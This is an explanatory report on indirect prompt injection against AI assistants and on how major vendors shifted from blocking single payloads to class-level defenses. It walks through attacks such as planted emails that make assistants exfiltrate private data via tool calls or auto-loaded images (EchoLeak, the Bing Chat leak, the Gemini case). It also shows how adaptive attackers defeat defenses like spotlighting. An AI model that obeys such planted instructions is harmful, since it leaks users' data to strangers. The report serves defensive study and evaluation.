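# How AI vendors moved from blocking single prompt injections to defending against the whole class

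## What prompt injection is, and what it means to fix a class of attacks

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a large language model, an AI system that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. The attacker gives the model instructions in ordinary language, and the model carries them out against the wishes of the people it works for. The term dates from 2022, when the usual attacker was a chatbot's own user trying to get around its rules. A more serious form, called indirect prompt injection, arrived with assistants that open web pages, documents and mail. Someone with no access to the assistant plants instructions in outside content, such as a web page or a message, that the assistant reads while working for someone else.

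Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) gave the first full statement of the problem in *Not what you've signed up for*. They used planted text to steer Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications built on OpenAI's GPT-4. They listed possible harms, including theft of personal data, fraud and false summaries. Email assistants were only just coming to market, but the list also included a kind of worm, a message that such an assistant reads and then sends on to other people.

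Vendors at first responded to reports of prompt injection by blocking the reported text or leak. Since 2024, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have added defenses against attacks that nobody has reported yet. Whether those defenses have made the whole class of attacks less dangerous depends on what counts as fixing a class, which depends on why prompt injection works.

### One stream of text

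Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize her twenty unread emails. One is from an attacker and contains an instruction to send her hotel booking to an outside address.

The assistant's software gives the model a block of text containing the developer's standing instructions and the user's request. The model replies with a tool call, a structured line of output that the software treats as a command, in this case to fetch mail. The software fetches the twenty messages, adds them to the same block and runs the model again. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), calls the combined text a "unified input". The model should then summarize the messages. If it instead produces a tool call that mails the booking to the attacker, the software executes that call with the user's permissions.

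Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, a Google DeepMind report, put this step into a formula. In simplified notation it is

y = M(combine(u, d, a))

where M is the model, u the user's request, d her private data, a the attacker's text and y the output. The attack succeeds if y contains a working call that carries d to the attacker. The attacker has to write a without knowing d, and often without knowing the exact wording of u. A strong attack is therefore one that works across many inboxes, which also makes it cheap to aim at many people.

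When an application combines a user's request with a stranger's text, no hard boundary separates the two. David C, a technical director at the UK National Cyber Security Centre, contrasted this with SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025. Programs use SQL to query databases, and attackers have long used web forms to insert their own commands into those queries. Programmers can fully prevent this with parameterized queries, which fix the command in advance and leave a slot for outside input that the database never interprets as a command. A language model has no such slot. Inside it, in his words, "there is only ever 'next token'", a token being a small piece of text. Developers can mark outside text or train the model to discount it, but both methods rely on a distinction that is not built into the model. Making models more capable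 does not solve the problem either, since Shi and colleagues found that models better at following instructions were in some cases easier to attack.

The assistant also cannot refuse the request. Refusal is the right answer to a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker, but here the user's request is legitimate and the planted passage sits among mail that she needs summarized. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the system has to ignore the injected instruction and still use the material around it.

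### Three levels of repair

Suppose a researcher reports the hotel-booking email to the vendor. The quickest repair is a filter that recognizes the email's payload, the particular text the attacker planted. This is a payload patch, and it fails as soon as the attacker rewrites the message. David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases because there are "infinite ways to rephrase" an attack. The new version may not even look like a command. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that reads like a colleague's follow-up on a restructuring. In testing, it worked half the time. To catch a message like that, a filter has to detect a lie, often without the context needed to do so. Training can also be too narrow, and He and colleagues warn that thousands of rewordings of one strategy may teach a model to resist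 only that strategy.

The vendor can instead block the route by which injected text does harm. Microsoft described an example in a July 2025 account of its defenses. Security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported that an injected instruction could make a Microsoft assistant include in its answer an image whose web address contained private data. When the user's browser loaded the image, the data went to the attacker's server. Microsoft blocked this form of data exfiltration, the sending of a user's private data to an attacker, and then took similar steps against certain untrusted links. Rewording the email no longer helps an attacker who depends on the image, but other routes may remain open, such as a tool that sends mail or writes to a public site.

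A class-level defense makes no assumption about the attack's text or route. It combines resistance, which keeps the model summarizing no matter what the attacker wrote, with containment, which limits what a misled model can do. David C cites a containment rule from an online discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, it should have only that party's privileges. A stranger cannot send mail from the user's account, so an assistant reading a stranger's message could not do so either. Closing routes and containment overlap. A vendor that closed every route out of the mailbox would have contained the attack, but it would have to know that it had found them all.

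### Odds and guarantees

Microsoft divides defenses by the kind of assurance they give. A probabilistic defense, such as training, text marking or most detectors, makes an attack less likely to succeed but may miss some instances. A deterministic defense guarantees that a particular attack will fail, even though the model's behavior varies from run to run. In the example, the mail software could refuse to let the assistant write to anyone outside the user's address book. Even if the model followed the email's instructions, the booking would not reach the attacker by mail. The guarantee covers only that outcome, so the rule would not stop the assistant from copying the booking into a shared calendar entry.

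Microsoft compares its approach to the way software makers handle memory-safety bugs, programming errors that let outside data overwrite memory a program relies on. Programmers have never found all of these bugs, so operating systems include protections such as data execution prevention, which doesn't remove the bug but stops the processor from running an attacker's code in memory reserved for data. Microsoft likewise assumes that some injections will get through to its assistants, and tries to design them so that those injections don't harm anyone.

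People disagree about how much a defense is worth if it only probably works. Willison (2025) rejects the common argument that stopping 99 percent of attacks is good enough because no security fix is perfect. Parameterized queries, correctly applied, stop SQL injection every time, and a programmer who makes a mistake can fix it and restore full protection. If they worked only 99 percent of the time, he argues, no activity that relies on SQL databases would be safe. His standard is the right one for any harm that a rule can exclude. But Microsoft calls deterministic detection of injections an open research problem, and it is hard to see what rule would stop an injection from distorting a summary. For harms like that, the choice is between a defense that only reduces the risk and not using the assistant.

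The division also affects what vendors count as a flaw. Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems treats prompt injection as a vulnerability only when it has a specific security impact. If the attacker's email can extract another user's data or perform privileged actions without the victim clicking anything, the flaw is critical. If the victim has to click, it is "important", one grade lower. If the email only changes what the summary says, Microsoft handles it as a content issue. This rule is sensible for sorting bug reports, since all input is meant to influence output. But it lets a vendor that closes a route count a vulnerability as fixed while the model remains as easy to mislead as before, and the false summaries on Greshake and colleagues' list of harms may never be counted.

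### Measuring how often attacks succeed

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts in a given test that achieve the attacker's goal. If testers place the hotel-booking email in 500 simulated inboxes and the assistant sends off the booking in 75 of them, the ASR is 15 percent.

The ASR depends on how testers combine the results of different attacks. Say they write three emails, which succeed in 10, 40 and 350 of the 500 inboxes. The average ASR is about 27 percent and the highest is 70 percent. Shi and colleagues report the highest because they expect an attacker to use whichever text works. They develop each attack on one set of invented conversations and score it on a separate set of 500, so that tuning a text to a few examples doesn't raise its score. An assistant that refuses to open mail is useless but has an ASR of zero, so He and colleagues also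 measure how often the system finishes the user's task, with and without an attack present.

The most important choice in testing a defense is whether the test is static or adaptive. A static test uses attacks written before the defense, or without regard to it. In an adaptive test, the attacker adjusts the attack to the defense. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, takes its standard from computer security, which assumes that the attacker knows the system's design and has ample computing power. "Adaptive" has two meanings that are often confused. An attacker may know how the defense works, or may try repeatedly and learn from each result, and the strongest attackers do both.

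CAISI's experiments with Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, show how much results from the two kinds of test can differ. The best existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time. CAISI then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks against the same model, and the best of these succeeded 81 percent of the time on tasks that had not been used to develop them. A low attack success rate on a static test may mean only that the defender has, in effect, patched the payloads in that test.

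Attack success rates also depend on the task and the number of attempts. In CAISI's tests, the average rate across five malicious tasks was 57 percent after one attempt and 80 percent after 25, with wide differences between tasks. VentureBeat reported a starker contrast in Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface without added safeguards, the success rate was 17.8 percent after one attempt and 78.6 percent after 200. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1 percent. If every attempt had an independent 17.8 percent chance, success would be nearly certain within 25 attempts. That the rate without safeguards was only 78.6 percent after 200 suggests that repeated attempts eventually succeed in some test cases but never in others. A success rate therefore means little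 unless the model, task, attacker and number of attempts are also reported.

### What would count as narrowing

Vendors and public bodies have largely stopped promising to solve prompt injection completely. Shi and colleagues write that training alone cannot fully solve the underlying weakness, citing an academic consensus. Microsoft calls indirect injection an "inherent risk" of how current models work. According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a December post about its AI browser, the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", much like scams aimed at people. David C reached a similar view that month and advised against using language models where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk. Poireault's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026) reports that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, which publishes widely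 used rankings of software risks, still described prompt injection as an "unresolved problem" in June 2026.

The best evidence against this pessimism comes from newer models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 let no attack through in 129 browser scenarios. This is a real advance, but it does not prove that the problem is solved. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true success rate of about 2 percent, and attackers do not choose their attacks at random. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0 percent of attacks on the same model succeeded within 15 attempts.

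A class of attacks can shrink a great deal without disappearing. The most direct sign of this would be a lower attack success rate (ASR) under adaptive attack, with the tasks, the attacker's resources and the number of attempts held constant. Lower ASR on static tests alone would not be enough evidence.

The improvement should also transfer to unfamiliar attacks and tools. Attackers already benefit from this kind of transfer, since the attacks that CAISI developed in a simulated office workspace also worked in simulated travel, banking and chat settings. A general defense should still work when the attack is in a calendar invitation instead of the hotel-booking email, or when the assistant gains a tool that was missing from its training.

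An average ASR counts an attack that produces one odd sentence in a summary the same as one that empties a mailbox, though the second does more harm. OpenAI's 2026 post adopts the aim of limiting harm when it compares an AI agent to a customer-service worker who will sometimes believe a false story, and whose employer therefore caps the refunds he can give. If containment works, the worst result of a successful injection should be less harmful even where the success rate does not fall.

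Finally, researchers should find fewer cases in shipped products where the same kind of leak returns through new wording or a neighboring feature after the vendor has announced a fix. Microsoft says it looks beyond each reported issue to its variants, so its record is a fair test of that policy. But the number of published findings also depends on how many people are looking, what vendors disclose and what they agree to call a vulnerability.

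## Whether researchers' reports drove the change

Outside researchers' reports led vendors to close particular leaks, sped up work on general defenses and supplied attacks to train them on. But the reports don't fully explain why vendors moved from patching leaks one at a time to defending against the whole class. In the two best-documented cases of 2025, the vendor had started on general defenses before the report arrived.

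### One leak, three vendors

Johann Rehberger reported the image leak to Microsoft on April 8, 2023. He had found that a comment or an advertisement on a web page could make Bing Chat give away other data on the same page. According to *Bing Chat*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, Microsoft told him on June 15 that it had put a fix in place, though he dates the fix to May in a later post. His earlier attacks had stopped working, and as far as he could tell, this was partly because the page could now load images from only a few of Microsoft's own sites.

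Other products had the same weakness, and their makers reacted differently. Rehberger reported it to OpenAI one day after reporting it to Microsoft, and OpenAI's decision was "won't fix", according to Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities in LLM apps (Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude)*. Anthropic received a report on July 12 and closed it on July 26. Claude stopped loading such images automatically and waited for the user to click, according to Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed*. ChatGPT kept leaking data until December. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, Rehberger recounts a live demonstration in which the theft still worked. The next day he noticed a change and had to run tests to find out what it was.

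OpenAI's first repair was partial. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* (2026), Rehberger wrote that OpenAI's Mac and iPhone apps had lacked the protection, that he had found ways around it elsewhere, and that OpenAI added stronger checks only around August 2025.

Rehberger reported the same kind of leak to all three vendors. Anthropic fixed it in two weeks and Microsoft in about ten, while OpenAI took more than eight months to release a partial fix. The products were not identical, and the Claude leak required the user to upload a file, but differences this large probably have more to do with the vendors than with the reports. Rehberger recalls that OpenAI had no bounty program in early 2023, so he had to report by email, and that he found little interest in fixing the problem.

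Microsoft's record on variants is weaker than its stated policy of looking for them suggests. After the Bing Chat fix, Rehberger found the same kind of leak in Azure AI Playground, a Microsoft tool for trying out models (Embrace The Red, *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground*). In June 2024 GitHub, which Microsoft owns, fixed a similar leak in its coding assistant, Copilot Chat. Willison, in *GitHub Copilot Chat*, called this "yet another example of the same vulnerability" and listed earlier cases at Google and Amazon. Microsoft may have searched for variants within Bing Chat and missed them in products that other teams ran.

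Outside research did influence Microsoft's general severity rules. Microsoft (2023) added AI categories to its severity classification that August, four months after Rehberger's report, and said it wanted a common framework for outside researchers and its own engineers. The current online version cites Rehberger as well as Greshake and colleagues in its entry on prompt injection. The classification determines which reports engineers have to act on, though it doesn't protect anyone by itself.

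### Google and the Gemini report

Google has publicly described in unusual detail what a single report changed. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025), a study of assistants that run on Google's Gemini models, reproduces Google's statement as an appendix. The researchers reported their findings through Google's bounty program on February 22, 2025. According to Google, the report described how attackers could use indirect prompt injection to misuse an assistant's tools, exfiltrate data and take control of applications or devices.

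Google and the researchers followed coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately and publishes it after an agreed time. Google asked for 90 days, which would have ended on May 23, and met the researchers on March 6. On June 13 it announced layered defenses for Gemini. It sent its statement for the paper on June 26, and the research came out in August.

According to the statement, Google "reprioritized" technical work and sped up "mitigations already in progress", assigning teams from the Gemini app, Workspace, Trust & Safety and AI Safety and setting tight deadlines. It added confirmation gates, which require the user's approval before the system acts, to operations that involved Workspace data, crossed from one application to another or controlled devices. It also improved its detection of suspicious links and deployed a classifier to filter out injected instructions.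 Google tested the changes by rerunning the researchers' attacks along with many variations on them.

Taken literally, "already in progress" means that Google had chosen at least some of these defenses before February 22, and that the report changed how soon they arrived. Other evidence also makes it unlikely that one paper accounts for the whole program. Google's June announcement, *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), traces the classifiers to a catalog of vulnerabilities collected through the company's bounty program, which means that many researchers contributed to them. An invited hacking event in Tokyo that April, in the middle of the disclosure period, produced more than 70 reports on Google's AI products and earned participants over $400,000 in rewards, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*.

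Google wrote the statement, though, and had reasons to look both responsive and prepared. It says it "rolled out or improved" the listed features, without specifying which already existed in February. It also credits the researchers with helping it "spot and shut down a novel prompt injection attack" but calls the reported scenarios "theoretical", and a company does not usually rearrange the work of several teams for a threat it considers theoretical.

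The report may have affected the confirmation gates most. They came to cover operations such as device control and moves between applications, which closely match the outcomes Nassi and colleagues had reported. Google could have already planned such gates but decided how far to extend them after reading the report. On this evidence, the case that the report sped up the defenses is good, the case that it had some influence on their scope is reasonable, and the case that it gave Google the idea of layering them is weak. Speeding up the defenses matters because it reduces users' exposure sooner.

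### EchoLeak

Aim Security, a startup, spent about three months analyzing Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs. In January 2025 it reported a flaw it named EchoLeak, now listed in the public vulnerability register as CVE-2025-32711. An attacker could obtain private data from Copilot by sending a single email, without the victim clicking on anything. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the flaw potentially exposed anything Copilot could access, including chat histories, stored documents and Teams conversations. Copilot's default settings had left most organizations at risk, but Aim knew of no customers who had been targeted.

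Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on its own servers in May, according to Windows Central, so customers had nothing to install. Aim and Microsoft made it public on June 11. Aim's co-founder, Adir Gruss, gave the fullest account of the months before that to Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*. He said Microsoft attempted a fix in April, then found further security issues around the flaw in May. Gruss thought five months was very long for such a repair, though his count seems to run to publication. He blamed the delay partly on the flaw's novelty, since it took time to reach the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them.

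Kundu gave a different account in the technology press article *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent*. Kundu wrote that Microsoft first tried to contain EchoLeak by blocking its pathways across the affected apps, but that this failed because AI is unpredictable and offers so many openings. If that were right, EchoLeak would be a clear example of piecemeal patching failing.

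It is probably a misreading of the interview. Gruss did tell Goldman that Microsoft "tried to block it in multiple paths across the chain" and failed. But the passage concerns Microsoft's efforts to prevent this kind of flaw, so he was probably describing the defenses Aim had to beat. In *EchoLeak*, a case study of the attack, Reddy and Gujral (2025) found that it got past an injection classifier and a link filter that Microsoft had already deployed, which supports this reading. Kundu's claim that the April fix was not enough does hold up. Neither Gruss nor Microsoft described that fix publicly in June, so it is unclear whether it was too narrow or incomplete.

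In Kundu's version, the report taught Microsoft that blocking single paths does not work. In the better-supported version, Microsoft already had several layers of defense and the attack went through all of them. The attack also sent data out through an automatically loaded image, a route Rehberger had reported in Bing Chat 21 months earlier. Two days after EchoLeak became public, Google wrote that the attack did not apply to Gemini, which does not display images from outside addresses.

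EchoLeak led to some further work. Microsoft said at the time that it was adding more "defense-in-depth" measures, meaning extra layers in case one fails, but did not name them. Gruss wanted a more basic change, a design that separates trusted instructions from untrusted data. His company sells protection for AI agents, so he had a commercial interest in calling the problem fundamental, but David C made the same diagnosis.

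### Defenses that came first

On March 28, 2024, ten months before Aim's report and almost eleven before the one on Gemini, Microsoft announced two general defenses against indirect injection. In *Azure AI announces Prompt Shields for Jailbreak and Indirect prompt injection attacks*, Zarfati (2024) presented Prompt Shields, a detector for injected instructions, and spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can tell it apart. The detector extended a jailbreak detector that Microsoft had released in November 2023. Zarfati's main example was an imaginary email assistant that a stranger's message tricks into giving away a password-reset link. Microsoft had thus publicly described much the same danger that EchoLeak later demonstrated in Microsoft's own product.

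The 2025 reports cannot have caused defenses that existed in 2024, but earlier outside work might have. Greshake and colleagues published in 2023, and Rehberger reported the image leak that April. When Microsoft described its defenses in July 2025, it cited Greshake and colleagues for the attack itself and noted that indirect injection was among the most widely used techniques in the AI vulnerabilities reported to it. Outsiders therefore probably helped bring the problem to Microsoft's attention. But Zarfati credits spotlighting to Microsoft's own research and security staff and names no outside report as the reason for either tool.

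OpenAI's December 2025 update to the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas is a clearer counterexample. The update added a newly trained model and stronger safeguards around it. OpenAI says it made these changes because its own automated attacker had discovered a class of attacks, including some strategies that had not appeared in its human testing or in outside reports. Outsiders cannot inspect those attacks, but OpenAI had little reason to hide any help from researchers, since it publicly invites them to report flaws. It was able to move quickly on attacks it had found itself, though it had taken eight months to begin acting on Rehberger's leak.

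| Date | Outside report or publication | Vendor's action | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Rehberger reports the image leak to Microsoft and OpenAI | OpenAI declines to fix it | Embrace The Red |
| June 2023 | | Microsoft confirms its fix in Bing Chat | Embrace The Red |
| July 2023 | Rehberger reports the leak in Claude | Anthropic fixes it in two weeks | Embrace The Red |
| December 2023 | | OpenAI partly fixes the leak in ChatGPT | Embrace The Red |
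| March 2024 | | Microsoft announces Prompt Shields for indirect attacks and spotlighting | Zarfati |
| January 2025 | Aim reports EchoLeak | | Goldman |
| February 2025 | Nassi, Cohen and Yair report the Gemini attacks | Google speeds up work in progress | Nassi and colleagues |
| May 2025 | | Microsoft fixes EchoLeak | Windows Central |
| June 2025 | EchoLeak becomes public | Google announces layered defenses | Google |
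| August 2025 | The Gemini research becomes public | OpenAI strengthens its check on web addresses | Embrace The Red |
| December 2025 | | OpenAI updates Atlas after internal testing | OpenAI |

Public records of what prompted these changes are patchy and probably omit some outside influence. In October 2024, Rehberger reported several ways around ChatGPT's first protection. He writes in Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* that he later saw relevant changes in the product but got no update from OpenAI, despite asking repeatedly over a month. An unannounced change looks like the vendor's own initiative to anyone who does not know about the report.

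### Products and customers

Vendors had other reasons to build general defenses. Most obviously, they were selling assistants that could do more, such as send email from a user's mailbox, so misreading a web page could lead to worse than a bad answer. OpenAI describes the agent in Atlas as one of its most general features, which it says makes the agent a more valuable target, and says it was working on defenses long before the launch. A company planning such a product can foresee the problem from the literature before anyone breaks the product.

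Customers also wanted protection. Microsoft offers Prompt Shields to developers and presents it as part of its answer to a trade-off. Organizations get more out of AI when they connect it to their own documents, but untrusted documents give attackers a way in. Gruss told Goldman that every Fortune 500 company he knew was "terrified" of putting agents into production. He would profit from that fear, but so would any vendor that could reduce it.

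Product plans and customer demand explain vendors' interest in general defenses better than the reports do. A vendor can't sell a mail assistant to a bank by promising only that it will resist attacks researchers have already reported. But plans and demand explain the timing of particular changes less well. Demand was presumably similar for Microsoft and OpenAI in the spring of 2023, yet only Microsoft closed the image route by June, after receiving a report. Google, in its statement, likewise dates its change of priorities to a particular report.

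The causes also affect one another. Companies fear agents partly because researchers publish demonstrations, and Aim gave *Fortune* its findings before anyone else. Agent launches, in turn, give researchers new products to break. A clean test of the reports' effect would compare vendors that received them with similar vendors that did not, but Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all received them. It seems that reports often determined when a vendor acted and sometimes how widely, while the decision to build general defenses had several causes.

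### From one report to many attacks

By 2026 Google had made outside reports a regular input to its general defenses. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes how Google collects attacks from its human testers, its automated testing, its bounty program, and public reports in blogs, press releases and social media. Staff reproduce each new attack, check whether it duplicates a known one, classify it by technique and impact, and assign it to an owner. It then goes into a central catalog.

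Next, a Google system called Simula generates synthetic variants of the cataloged attacks. Google retrains its machine-learning detectors on some of these variants and tests whether they catch the rest. It also uses the new examples to revise the instructions given to defenses that are themselves language models, and to train Gemini to ignore commands embedded in data. Finally, it measures a defense's effect by simulating attacks on Gmail, Docs and other applications with that defense switched on and then off. Gavish reports that the new workflow increased synthetic data generation by 75 percent.

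In this process, when a researcher reports one malicious email, the vendor now generates a family of attacks from it and uses them to improve its defenses, instead of blocking only that email. This is the most concrete link between outside reports and class-level defense at any of the four vendors, although Gavish does not say how much of the catalog comes from outsiders.

How widely the result applies depends on how much the variants differ. Google can use a validation set derived from the same cataloged attacks to test whether a detector copes with new versions of a known idea, but not whether it copes with an idea nobody has cataloged. He and colleagues warn about this narrowness. New reports are valuable to Google because they can contain ideas that its own generator would not produce. Gavish reports a fall in the success rate of attacks on Gemini but gives no figure.

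Payload patches are still in use. Google's staff can quickly change rules in a central policy engine, which Gavish says the company uses for "point fixes", including filters that match a pattern of text. Retraining a model takes longer than editing a rule, so a narrow block can protect users in the meantime. That seems a sensible use of a payload patch, provided the retraining follows.

### Which reports count

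Bounty rules affect which attacks researchers report to a vendor. Google (2023) published its first criteria for AI bug reports in October 2023, based partly on tactics that its own testers had identified. It handled these reports under its program for product abuse. According to Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, a security flaw requires a fix, whereas an abuse risk is often inherent in a feature and calls for protections around it. Google's rules therefore already favored general protections over a single fix when the Gemini report came in.

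In October 2025, Google announced a separate AI bug bounty program in *How we’re securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025). According to heise's *AI bug bounty programme pays up to 30,000 US dollars per bug*, an injection qualifies if the victim cannot see it and it changes the state of the victim's account or a connected product. Google's examples include an injection that makes Google Home unlock a door and one that sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker, according to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*. SecurityWeek lists rewards of up to $20,000 for attacks that alter a victim's account or data in Google's main products, and up to $15,000 for the theft of sensitive data.

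The same week, the press reported that Google had declined to fix a flaw in Gemini. Viktor Markopoulos, a researcher at the security company FireTail, had shown that Gemini would follow instructions hidden from its user in an email or calendar invitation. Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) and TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* report that Google treated this as social engineering, the manipulation of people. The decision is consistent with rules based on impact, since hidden text that only distorts a summary does not alter an account, but it is harder to defend on technical grounds. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* notes that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted the same test, which suggests that a general defense was available.

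Many smaller vendors give researchers nowhere to send such a finding. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36 percent had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Only 18 percent mentioned AI risks in their policies. Ten vendors explicitly accepted reports of prompt injection, and four explicitly excluded them. Vendors that excluded any category of AI flaw most often said that it had no demonstrated impact or was expected model behavior, while others said that they could not reproduce or patch such flaws. Vendors that exclude flaws because they cannot patch them assume that a report is useful only if it leads to a specific repair, and Google's catalog is evidence against that.

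Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with academic papers and recorded incidents, and found that bounty rules lagged behind both. Seven companies made AI-related changes to their policies in 2023, and at least twenty did in 2024. Researchers were generally working on these attacks before vendors had decided whether to accept reports of them, so a vendor's bounty records don't reliably show what outsiders knew and when.

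The safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March covers third-party injections that can hijack a user's agent into taking a harmful action or leaking sensitive data, but only if they work at least 50 percent of the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, though OpenAI runs occasional private programs for them. The 50 percent threshold spares reviewers from chasing results they cannot reproduce, but it is high for this kind of attack. The restructuring email that worked half the time in testing would only just qualify. An attacker whose email works one time in five can send it to a thousand people and expect about 200 successes, but a researcher who finds that email has no claim to a reward.

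## Marking outside text as untrusted

A developer can help a model tell a stranger's email from the user's request by altering the email so that it looks different from everything else, and telling the model not to follow instructions in text that looks that way. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) named this method spotlighting in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*. A simpler method leaves the email unchanged and adds a reminder next to it. Both are probabilistic class-level defenses that stop many attacks written without them in mind, but usually far fewer of those written to beat them.

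### Delimiting, datamarking and encoding

Spotlighting has two steps. First, software changes the outside text before the model sees it. Then, in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, the developer describes the change and forbids the model to obey anything in the changed text. Hines and colleagues at Microsoft describe three versions. Suppose the user wants a summary of an email that reads "Lunch is at noon."

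Delimiting puts a marker at each end of the outside text, so the model receives `<< Lunch is at noon. >>`. The system prompt identifies the markers and tells the model never to obey instructions between them. The method is easy to add and leaves the words intact, but an attacker who learns the markers can imitate them. Hines and colleagues include delimiting only for comparison and advise against using it.

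Datamarking marks a document as untrusted throughout its text. The software replaces each space with a chosen character, so the model receives `Lunch^is^at^noon.` The system prompt explains that this character separates the document's words and that the model should take no new instructions from text marked this way. Datamarking did not lower the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo on four standard language benchmarks, including question answering and film-review sentiment. It is poorly suited to some material, such as program code.

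Encoding changes the text completely. In base64, a common way of writing data as letters and digits, the email becomes `THVuY2ggaXMgYXQgbm9vbi4=`. The system prompt tells the model to decode and summarize the document, and not to change its task in response to anything inside. Only a capable model can do this well. GPT-4 handled most benchmark tasks as well as before, while GPT-3.5-Turbo did much worse and sometimes made decoding errors or invented content.

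Hines and colleagues assume that attackers will eventually obtain the system prompt, so they suggest choosing a new random marker for each request. An attacker has a 1 in N^k chance of guessing a marker of k characters, each drawn from a set of N, or 1 in 3.2 million for five characters drawn from a set of 20. The software can also vary where it inserts the markers. These steps make the marker hard to forge, but an email can still get the model to follow its instructions without imitating the marker.

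### Microsoft's tests in 2024

Hines and colleagues generated 1,000 documents containing variations on one simple payload, which told the model to drop its task and reply with a single keyword. They counted an attack as successful only if the keyword replaced the answer, so a proper summary that mentioned the keyword counted as a failed attack. This made scoring easy, but the test covered only a narrow and rather obvious kind of injection.

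When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarized these documents without a defense, between 50 and 60 percent of the attacks succeeded. Telling the model to ignore instructions in the document made almost no difference. Delimiters cut the success rate by about half, datamarking cut it to 3.1 percent, and encoding cut it to zero. In question answering with datamarking, 8.0 percent of attacks succeeded on GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1.0 percent on GPT-4. With encoding, 1.8 percent succeeded on GPT-3.5-Turbo.

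The paper's headline result, a fall from more than 50 percent to below 2 percent, matches the encoding results on GPT-3.5-Turbo. But Hines and colleagues advise against using encoding with that model because it reads encoded text poorly. A model that misreads a document may also misread the attacker's instruction, so some of the apparent protection may have come from poor reading. This objection applies less to the datamarking results, since datamarking did not hurt the model's other work.

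Hines and colleagues also tried putting sample attacks and correct responses in the system prompt, which brought the ASR below 5 percent. They distrusted this result because their samples and their test attacks reflected the same knowledge of how attackers write. The same doubt applies, less strongly, to their spotlighting results, which also came from a fixed set of attacks.

"Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting" acknowledges that it isn't clear why spotlighting helps, and compares it to an older method of telephone signaling. Networks once sent control tones down the same line as callers' voices. Using separate frequencies kept ordinary speech from triggering the controls by accident, but it didn't stop people who deliberately imitated the tones to get free calls. By this analogy, spotlighting should work best against accidental injections, where a model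 carries out instructions that an honest sender meant for a human reader.

### Google's retest on Gemini 2.0

Shi and colleagues gave spotlighting a much harder test. Their version, like datamarking, inserted a special token throughout the outside text. The user asked Gemini 2.0 to summarize a meeting invitation in which an attacker had planted text. The attack succeeded if Gemini wrote the user's passport number into the description of the shared event.

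Three automated attackers searched for the most effective text. Actor Critic and TAP used language models to write and revise candidates, while Beam Search added strings of random-looking tokens. Actor Critic and Beam Search could also use the probability that Gemini would produce the harmful output, while TAP could use only Gemini's output. In the static test, Shi and colleagues had the attackers develop their texts against an undefended Gemini, then turned the defense on. In the adaptive test, the defense was on throughout the search.

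The table gives each attacker's highest ASR, in percent, against four defenses that alter the prompt. Without a defense, the rates in the same scenario were 96.8% for Actor Critic, 98.6% for Beam Search and 100% for TAP.

| Defense | Actor Critic, static | Actor Critic, adaptive | Beam Search, static | Beam Search, adaptive | TAP, static | TAP, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | 18.0 | 82.4 | 13.0 | 64.8 | 75.2 | 82.2 |
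| Sample attacks shown beforehand | 46.2 | 59.8 | 34.4 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 98.4 |
| Paraphrasing by another model | 53.0 | 31.2 | 17.6 | 4.8 | 77.4 | 95.2 |
| Warning after the outside text | 5.8 | 8.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 10.8 |

Spotlighting lowered Actor Critic's ASR by about 79 percentage points in the static test but only about 14 in the adaptive one, so most of the protection depended on the attacker not having practiced on marked text. TAP's attacks mostly got through even in the static test, so adapting them added little. Adapting didn't take an unusually long search either. TAP found its best text against spotlighting after 1,080 queries to the model and Actor Critic after 3,640, though Beam Search needed about 25,000.

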